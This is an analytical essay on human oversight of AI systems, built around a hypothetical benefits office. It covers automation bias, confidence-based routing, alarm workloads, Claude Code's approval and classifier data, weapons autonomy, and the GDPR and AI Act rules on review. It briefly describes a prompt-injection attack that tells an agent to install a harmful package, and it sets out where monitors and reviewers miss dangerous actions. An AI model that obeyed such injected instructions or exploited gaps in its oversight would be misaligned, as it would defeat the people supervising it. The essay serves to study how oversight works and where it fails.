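Another remedy is cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants decide before they saw the AI's advice, made others wait for it, and showed it to others only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. MASAI used a mild version by hiding the marks until the end of the reading. Because it did this for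 everyone in the AI group, the trial can't show whether the delay mattered.

If the benefits tool also held back its verdict for 30 seconds on each of 100 flagged claims a week, the office would lose 50 minutes of work. That is a small loss if caseworkers read the form in the meantime, but they may do something else. Asking them to record a provisional decision before they see the verdict makes them more likely to read the form, and gives the office a record of who changed their mind.

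General training in using AI does not fully protect people from bad machine advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked on six written cases, and half of the doctors could consult a language model whose advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the ones whose model had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped a little. The office might do better to spend its training budget on the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend.

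### Sending each case to a person or the machine

Based on the radiologists' mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues argued that unless people learn to use AI advice better, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, rather than to a person with AI help.

An invented example shows when this helps. Suppose a new version of the tool chooses which of six rates of rent support applies to each of the week's 1,000 claims. It reports high confidence on 600 claims and gets 90% of them right. It reports low confidence on the other 400 and gets 65% right. Caseworkers working alone get 70% of all claims right, but 75% of the low-confidence ones, perhaps because those claims come with handwritten letters.

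| Who decides | Right on the 600 | Right on the 400 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 540 | 260 | 800 (80%) |
| Caseworkers alone | 400 | 300 | 700 (70%) |
| Tool decides the 600, caseworkers the 400 | 540 | 300 | 840 (84%) |

The combination beats both, although the caseworkers are worse than the tool on average. The gain over the tool alone is:

share of claims sent to people × (people's accuracy on those claims − the tool's accuracy on them)

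In this example, the gain is 0.4 × (75% − 65%), or 4 percentage points. If caseworkers scored only 60% on the 400 unsure claims, they would get 240 right, and the total would be 780, or 78%, which is below the 80% the tool scores alone. They could still average 70% overall by getting 460 of the other 600 right, so the office can't tell from their average score whether routing will help.

The office therefore has to test caseworkers on the kind of claim it plans to send them, without showing them the tool's answer. A small test won't measure their accuracy precisely enough. If they got 75 of 100 such claims right, the 95% confidence interval would be about 66% to 82%, so their true accuracy might be barely better than the tool's 65%.

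Routing would also require caseworkers who now read 100 claims a week to read 400. If they hurried, their accuracy might well fall below the 65% at which the benefit disappears. The office could send them only the claims where the tool's confidence is lowest, but it would have to measure both accuracies again for those claims.

Nobody would read the 60 claims on which the tool is confident and wrong. If these errors were random, the office might accept them, unless the law required a person to be involved. But nearly all of them might come from people who rent a room in someone else's home, and the tool would then give the same people the wrong rate month after month. The office would discover this only by checking a random sample of the claims on which the tool is confident.

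All of this assumes that the tool's confidence is informative. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of how public bodies check AI, shows that this assumption can fail badly. Yorke used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She tried eight reasonable set-ups, such as leaving out the examples or asking the model to reason before it answered. Their accuracy was similar, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%.

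Yorke then applied a rule to each set-up that sent a label to a person if its confidence score was below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, the rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the labels to review. With her default set-up, it sent 36.0%, and 83.6% of the remaining labels matched the human coding. When the model reasoned first, it sent only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest matched. For every 1,000 questions, about 105 mismatched labels would go unreviewed under the default set-up, and about 310 when the model reasoned first.

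The rule was hypothetical, and Yorke did not test any reviewers. Her method took the score from one point in the model's output. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer, so the result does not show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. But a real office could also take the score too early, and the tool's overall accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

It would also be unsafe to send people only the 291 questions on which the eight set-ups disagreed. On another 191, all eight gave the same label, but it differed from the human coders' label. Those 191 are more than half of the default set-up's mismatches, and no reviewer would have seen them. The human coders may have been wrong about some of them, since a question about a women's refuge can reasonably count as crime or as social welfare, but someone would have to read them to find out.

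A careful reviewer can correct only the cases that reach her. Some of the British guidance that Yorke analysed recommends testing the triggers that send cases to a person. The benefits office should test them before launch and whenever the provider changes the model or its instructions. It should also keep a weekly count of the claims that each trigger sends to caseworkers. If an update cut that number from 360 to 9, the caseworkers might mistake the drop for a quiet week.

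## Machines acting under human supervision

A trigger that sends a case to a caseworker helps only if the system waits for her answer, and an agent often doesn't. Suppose the benefits office buys an agent that requests missing documents, updates records and sends letters by itself. It takes about 50 actions on each of 200 claims a day, or about 10,000 actions in all, while a caseworker supervises it. Supervising the agent is harder to do well than processing the claims, though it may look easier.

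### Why watching is harder than doing

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating industrial processes may add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. She pointed out that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her warning that losing the easy parts of a task can make its difficult parts harder. For example, when a problem appears in a claim, a supervisor has to work the claim out from the beginning, whereas a caseworker who gathered the documents herself already knows it.

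Operators usually still have to notice when the machine fails and take over from it. Automation makes people worse at both. *Inner Airmanship* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's observation that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them. Machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, so operators need the most skill when they have had the least practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's first irony, that operators become more important as control systems become more advanced.

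Supervisors' attention also fades over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on watching a radar screen. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Supervisors can also lose track of what is going on. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an automated adviser for navigation decisions and then made it fail. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than people who had worked by hand. Those who had kept some part in the decisions did better than those who had worked with full automation.

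### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the operator had been running the car for about 19 minutes. Uber relied on her to step in if the system failed. Bus & Motorcoach News reports that a camera inside the car showed her looking down towards her phone for an extended period.

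The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. *Blind Spot* reports that with 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary object. It then identified her as a moving bicycle and dropped the plan. Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually. The system alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact, less time than a car at 40 miles an hour takes to travel four metres.

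The alert came too late for anyone to respond. Volvo's built-in emergency braking was also off whenever the computer was driving, so the operator's attention was the only safeguard left. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing one. Both findings seem fair. An operator who was looking ahead would have had several seconds to brake on a lit street. The developers had a reason to disable the emergency braking, since a car that brakes hard unnecessarily can cause a crash. But they replaced an unreliable machine safeguard with a person's attention during long, uneventful drives, and researchers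 had known for decades that attention is also unreliable in those conditions.

### Three kinds of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for organising supervision, partly in response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It separates two layers. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, any people who do the work with it, and the organisation's rules for doing it. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor that work, along with their duties, tools and procedures. One person can have a role in both layers.

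Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of oversight. For the benefits office's agent, they might look like this:

| Oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The caseworker on duty | Alerts about single actions | Stop an action, correct a record, pause the agent |
| Systemic | A manager and the provider's engineers | Patterns over weeks, such as more errors on farm workers' claims | Remove a permission, change the alarm, retrain the model |
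| Compliance | The office's legal officer | Whether the office is meeting its legal duties and the provider its contract | Order changes, suspend the agent |

In Tempe, the operator was responsible for real-time oversight. The decisions to cut the crew to one and leave the emergency braking off belonged to systemic oversight, as did checking the camera footage to see how often operators looked at their phones. An organisation that considers only the operator will overlook such decisions.

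The framework also sets out three increasingly demanding aims for oversight. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. If the agent stops because it can't match a claimant to a payroll record, the caseworker needs to know what it has already done, or she may send the same letter twice. The second is error detection, which is harder because the agent doesn't stop and she has to notice the mistake herself. The third is synergy, which also requires her to leave the agent's correct actions alone, since changing them can do as much harm as missing a mistake.

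Whatever the aim of supervision, the supervisor needs the right information in time, and must notice it and interpret it correctly. She also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical way to intervene at that moment. Gaube and colleagues warn that if people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so, the organisation has only an illusion of human control.

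The framework's designers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role exposed the risk that each of two overseers would leave a problem to the other. That is a useful result for a planning exercise, but the trials were not independent and did not measure whether the framework prevents accidents.

### The supervisor's workload

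The caseworker can't read 10,000 actions a day, so the office installs an alarm that pauses suspicious actions until she has checked them. Suppose 10 of the day's actions are harmful, such as sending one claimant's documents to another. The alarm catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- Harmful actions flagged: 90% × 10 = 9
- Harmless actions flagged: 2% × 9,990 = about 200

That makes 209 alerts, of which only 4% are real. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes almost ten and a half hours, and the alarm still misses one harmful action a day. The caseworker must dismiss about 22 false alerts for every real one, which trains her to dismiss alerts. If she recognised only half of the real ones, four or five more harmful actions would go ahead with her approval.

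One way the office could reduce the load or the harm is to have her approve only the actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's public interface appear irreversible, which would be 80 out of 10,000. The table compares this option with others, and all its other figures are invented.

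| Choice | What she checks each day | Time | Harmful actions she never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 209 alerts | 10.4 hours | 1 |
| Original alarm, fewer permissions | 202 alerts | 10.1 hours | 0.5 |
| Alarm with a tenth of the false-alarm rate | 29 alerts | 1.4 hours | 1 |
| Random sample, no alarm | 200 actions | 10 hours | 9.8 |
| Approval of irreversible actions only | 80 actions | 4 hours | 6, all reversible |

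In the second row, the agent can no longer change bank details, which accounted for 100 of its daily actions and 5 of the harmful ones. Her workload hardly changes, but the restriction prevents half of the agent's harmful actions, however tired she is. Someone else has to make the 100 changes and may also make mistakes.

Improving an alarm saves the most time when it reduces false alarms. If the alarm caught 99% of harmful actions instead of 90%, the office would miss only one every ten days, but the caseworker would have just as many alerts to read. Making the alarm less sensitive tends to reduce false alarms but miss more harm. A provider that advertises only the catch rate omits the false alarm rate, which determines how many staff the office will need.

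Random sampling is a poor way to stop harm, since a daily sample of 200 actions would include a harmful one only about once a week. It is better for estimating how often the agent does harm overall, but it is very slow at measuring what the alarm misses. With one harmful action among 9,791 unflagged ones, the same sample would find one about every ten weeks. The office would learn faster by planting test actions that look dangerous but do nothing and counting how many the alarm and the caseworker catch.

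The last row assumes that 4 of the 10 harmful actions are irreversible. The other 6 go ahead, and they will cause harm unless someone notices and reverses them before a claimant misses the rent. The estimate of 80 may also be too low for this office. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and nearly half of the actions in its data come from software engineering. An agent that writes to claimants all day would therefore need many more approvals.

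The Pentagon has adopted selective approval for its own software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, rules in force since September 2026 require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety. Other AI-generated code must still go through review and testing about as strict as that for human-written code.

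The benefits office can combine these measures. It could first take away any permission the agent doesn't need, then require approval for letters that refuse or stop a payment, and use the alarm for the rest.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

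To test how well people check requests, a research company working for Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that decides which actions to block, stopped 89% of the same commands.

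The testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These figures come from Anthropic and support its own product decision. In August 2026, the company began making automatic checking the default for most of its plans, which moved many users from being in the loop to being on the loop. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the study, a number the workload calculation requires.

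Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that people who have to approve every few steps will stop checking. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, for example by telling it to install a harmful package as if this were a routine part of running tests. He prefers the option of giving agents fewer permissions, to keep them away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems.

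People seem to review whole plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to approve single actions. A user may reject a plan because she dislikes it rather than because it is dangerous, but she has at least read it. This gives the benefits office a reason to have the agent present its plan for a difficult claim once, instead of asking for permission 50 times.

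Experienced users supervise differently from new users. In Anthropic's February study, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

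That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that people were catching dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which agents need more help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As with routing, these pauses don't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

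### When the work outgrows the reviewers

People can review what an agent has produced instead of watching it work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of review among 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

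The company as a whole submitted 3.1 times as many changes, but it had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Automated review filled much of the gap.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes grew so much. For every 100 changes the company had handled before, it now handled 310, and the number that got no written comment from a person rose from about 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. People's capacity for careful review seems to have stayed about the same while the number of changes grew.

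The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. An approval without comment may also be enough for a trivial change, although the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61.

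In public code projects, a few people who run many agents seem to account for much of the shortfall in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that changes with signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among people who ran many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. The rate for the same kind of contributor was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the shortfall.

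He and his colleagues advise organisations to set targets for review depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. The benefits office should do the same before it lets the agent handle more claims. If it doubles the agent's work and keeps one supervisor, the original alarm will produce over 400 alerts a day, and she will have to ignore most of them or approve them unread.

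### Weapons as the hardest case

Wood considers military use the hardest case because soldiers have very little time, often make life-and-death decisions, and may not be able to ask anyone else for help. Since about 2013, campaigners and many governments have argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they have not agreed on a definition.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three requirements for human control of weapons in 2015. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must make effective control possible. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven suggested that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and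 that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and can bear responsibility.

On either account, being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. An officer who approves a target lacks that control if he has only five seconds to decide and can't see whether civilians are nearby. A ship's crew may have meaningful control without approving each shot, if they understand their defensive gun and switch it on only during a missile attack.

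In the United States, a Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". That can mean judgment about when and where to use a weapon, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 wording. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

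Military planners are preparing for less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine states that people currently initiate actions, but it describes a future shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. It also states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official's assurance covers only the present, while the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

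According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials on 30 September to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a further memo set deadlines for that work two months later.

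The best argument for faster machine decisions is that delay can also kill people. A crew under attack from missiles or a swarm of drones may have seconds to respond, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September order that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The order speeds up approval of the equipment but does not change the rules for using it in operations. Supporters of autonomy also point out that tired and frightened soldiers make terrible mistakes.

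Opponents reply that speed removes the time people need for judgement. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and someone has to weigh the two in each situation. A machine can also repeat a mistake across many targets before anyone notices, and two opposing systems might escalate a fight faster than their commanders could stop it. Supervision failed in such conditions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software.

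Much depends on what commanders do with the time that AI saves. If a system cuts target preparation from an hour to ten minutes, a commander could use the other 50 minutes to find out who is in the building, or could approve six targets in the hour instead of one. According to the new doctrine, AI will "increase the tempo of operations", which sounds more like approving more targets. The software company made a similar choice about its code, but it could usually reverse a bad change.

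There is little direct evidence on how well soldiers supervise AI in combat. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an earlier brief that most research on trust between people and machines had studied older kinds of automation, and called for experiments under operational conditions. Until more are done, the safest way to gain speed is probably to limit in advance what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. A ship's gun that can fire only at incoming missiles, for the few minutes of an attack, has far less opportunity to hit the wrong target than a drone that spends hours over a town looking for people who resemble fighters. One operator watching 20 such drones could not check each target in time.

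## What the law requires of human review

EU law restricts automated decisions about loans, jobs and benefits. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced an older EU rule in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, unlike recommending a film.

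The rule allows an organisation to fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still give her side of the story, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The benefits office could hardly rely on consent, because a claimant who needs the money is not free to refuse, so it would normally need a national law.

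Awarding a benefit also has legal effects, and the office pays 900 claims a week without anyone reading them. On a literal reading of Article 22, it needs legal authority to automate those payments, although few claimants will object to them. Refusals can do much more harm, but they fall outside the article as long as a caseworker really makes the decision.

### When the score is already the decision

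A German case showed how hard it can be to say who made a decision. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

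The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank about the score, but the bank had not calculated it. SCHUFA had, but it would owe no explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

The ruling means that whoever acted last did not necessarily make the legally relevant decision. A loan officer who has to confirm each refusal is in the loop, but that decision may have been made before the file reached her. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their causal test helps to frame the question of when the decision was made but does not answer it.

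The court did not say what percentage of refusals would show that a bank draws strongly on a score. For the benefits office, which runs its own tool, the more pressing question is whether the caseworker has any real influence on a refusal.

### What makes involvement meaningful

The EU's data protection regulators said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on the outcome, the decision is still solely automated. A caseworker would probably fail this test if she saw only a score and a draft letter, or if she needed a manager's permission to depart from the draft.

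Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, similarly says that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation and consider factors it left out. Under its guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put this idea into law by defining a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. But it also lets organisations automate more kinds of significant decision than EU law does, provided they offer safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

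### Provider and deployer duties under the AI Act

The AI Act adds to the GDPR's rules on decisions by regulating the systems that help to make them. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, and identify any that the deployer should carry out. How much oversight is necessary depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

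Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, also lists duties to ensure that input data are relevant and representative, and to suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise. The duty about input data applies only to the extent that the deployer controls the data.

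The first column of this table paraphrases the five abilities that Article 14 requires overseers to have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The other two columns contain invented examples.

| The overseer must be able to | The provider could | The benefits office could |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly | State how often it misreads handwritten letters | Give caseworkers time to compare the letters with the tool's figures |
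| Stay aware of automation bias | Show the verdict only after a first decision | Measure how often caseworkers accept wrong verdicts |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explain that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of fraud | Include misleading scores in its training |
| Ignore, override or reverse an output | Provide a button that does each of these | Make sure nobody loses a bonus for using it |
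| Stop the system safely | Let the office stop the scoring without stopping payments | Decide who may do this, and who checks claims in the meantime |

The second row is the weakest in practice. The Act requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but people who know about a bias can still have it. Planted errors still misled the doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course. Article 14 also doesn't give a number for "effectively", such as the share of wrong outputs that overseers should catch. Baum and Laux consider this a difficult problem, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

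Identifying people remotely by their face or another physical feature is the only use for which the law specifies a minimum number of human reviewers. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police, border and asylum work is exempt.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective. As worded, Article 22 only requires a person to take part in the decision, which would include someone who approves everything unread. The regulators' guidelines narrow this difference, since they do not accept a token reviewer under Article 22 either.

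An office could also satisfy Article 14 but break Article 22. Suppose it uses the 48-hour objection rule for refusal letters and employs enough well-trained staff to catch most of the bad ones. That might be effective oversight, but many claimants would still receive a refusal that no one had read, which Article 22 forbids unless an exception applies.

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet. Most of them were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. Systems for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for benefits, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are safety components of products such as lifts must comply from 2 August 2028.

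### The draft European standard

Providers need more detail than Article 14 offers, and the technical standards meant to supply it are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures by the two European standards bodies to have key standards ready by the end of 2026. One measure was to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

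Human oversight now has its own draft European standard, prEN 18229-3. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still referred readers to a planned document that combined oversight with logging and transparency. DIN, the German standards body, lists the new draft's contents in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. Under the process described in ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the responsible working group next resolves the comments, so the draft may still change. Compliance will be voluntary, but if the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

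The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories. In a retrospective review, a manager at the benefits office might read a sample of last month's refusals. She could correct the tool and reopen those cases, but some claimants would already have missed their rent. In an alert-triggered intervention, the system might pause a letter with an unusual amount until a caseworker had checked it, but this catches only mistakes that trigger an alert. In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system as it runs, so lapses in attention are a problem.

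Other headings in the draft cover reaction time, overload and cases where no person could technically intervene in time. Two more sections cover when a provider may leave oversight measures to the deployer and what limits apply to the remaining risk. These two could be the most important, because without such limits a provider could sell a tool that makes many mistakes and write in the manual that caseworkers should check everything.

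DIN lists testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it, which suggests that the standard may require more than a warning. A provider that reported only that its users had watched a video about automation bias would not have tested for it. A useful test would count only the mistakes that people would not have made without the tool.

The draft also covers four ways to intervene, which correspond to the last two rows of the table. A caseworker disregards a score if she decides without it. She overrides a refusal if she replaces it with her own decision before it takes effect, and reverses it if she undoes it afterwards. The fourth way, a transition to a safe state, stops the system without causing new harm. Buttons for all four would be useful, but reversing a refusal does not undo an eviction it has already caused.

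### California's rule on dismissals

California's SB 947 has a narrower subject, the discipline and dismissal of employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", they must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system, that a person reviewed the decision, and whom to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data that the system used.

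The law is stricter than the European rules when a reviewer doubts the output. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If someone shows in a lawsuit that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

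The bill's weak point is what it accepts as corroboration. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", but the final text lets her use the same data that produced the output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because he scanned too few parcels. A manager could confirm the low count in his scan records and consider the recommendation corroborated, without checking whether a broken scanner had caused it.

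Employers may also deny that they relied "primarily" on the system, for example by saying that the score was one of five things they considered. The law does not define the term, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out. The law is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have applied to hiring and promotion and protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would not worry a large employer much, although plaintiffs can also seek punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

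### Whether oversight rules make things worse

All of these laws assume that human reviewers can do the required job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way such policies require. He argued that the policies then do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty system on the grounds that someone will catch its mistakes. When no one does, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer. Green concluded that oversight rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". He wanted agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

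Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the charge to companies and commentators. They compare talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly its products are. They point out that the law encourages such talk, because an organisation that can claim human involvement escapes the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. They accept the phrase for training, where people's feedback changes the model, but not for systems in use, where a decision about a loan, for example, doesn't feed back into the model.

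Organisations have a real incentive to claim human involvement falsely, but Wilson and colleagues don't measure how often they do so. Regulators who followed their own guidelines would not accept such a claim. The incentive is also much weaker under the AI Act, because a system that assesses people's eligibility for benefits can be high-risk even if a caseworker makes every final decision.

Some of the strongest evidence for Green's view comes from a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their oversight did not prevent the discriminatory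 system from discriminating. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

These people did not reject biased advice more often than fair advice, although they departed from the advice in 45% of cases, which an auditor might take as a sign of vigorous review.

One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Even a careful caseworker who reviews one claim at a time cannot see that the benefits tool wrongly flags people with irregular incomes far more often than others, but a manager who compares the two groups every month can. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument against relying on individual reviewers for fairness than against oversight in general. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's summary, also recommends going beyond human checks of AI suggestions.

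Defenders of oversight reply that it sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions drivers who took over from a self-driving car in danger and child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It concludes that the law should require tests of oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, adds that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

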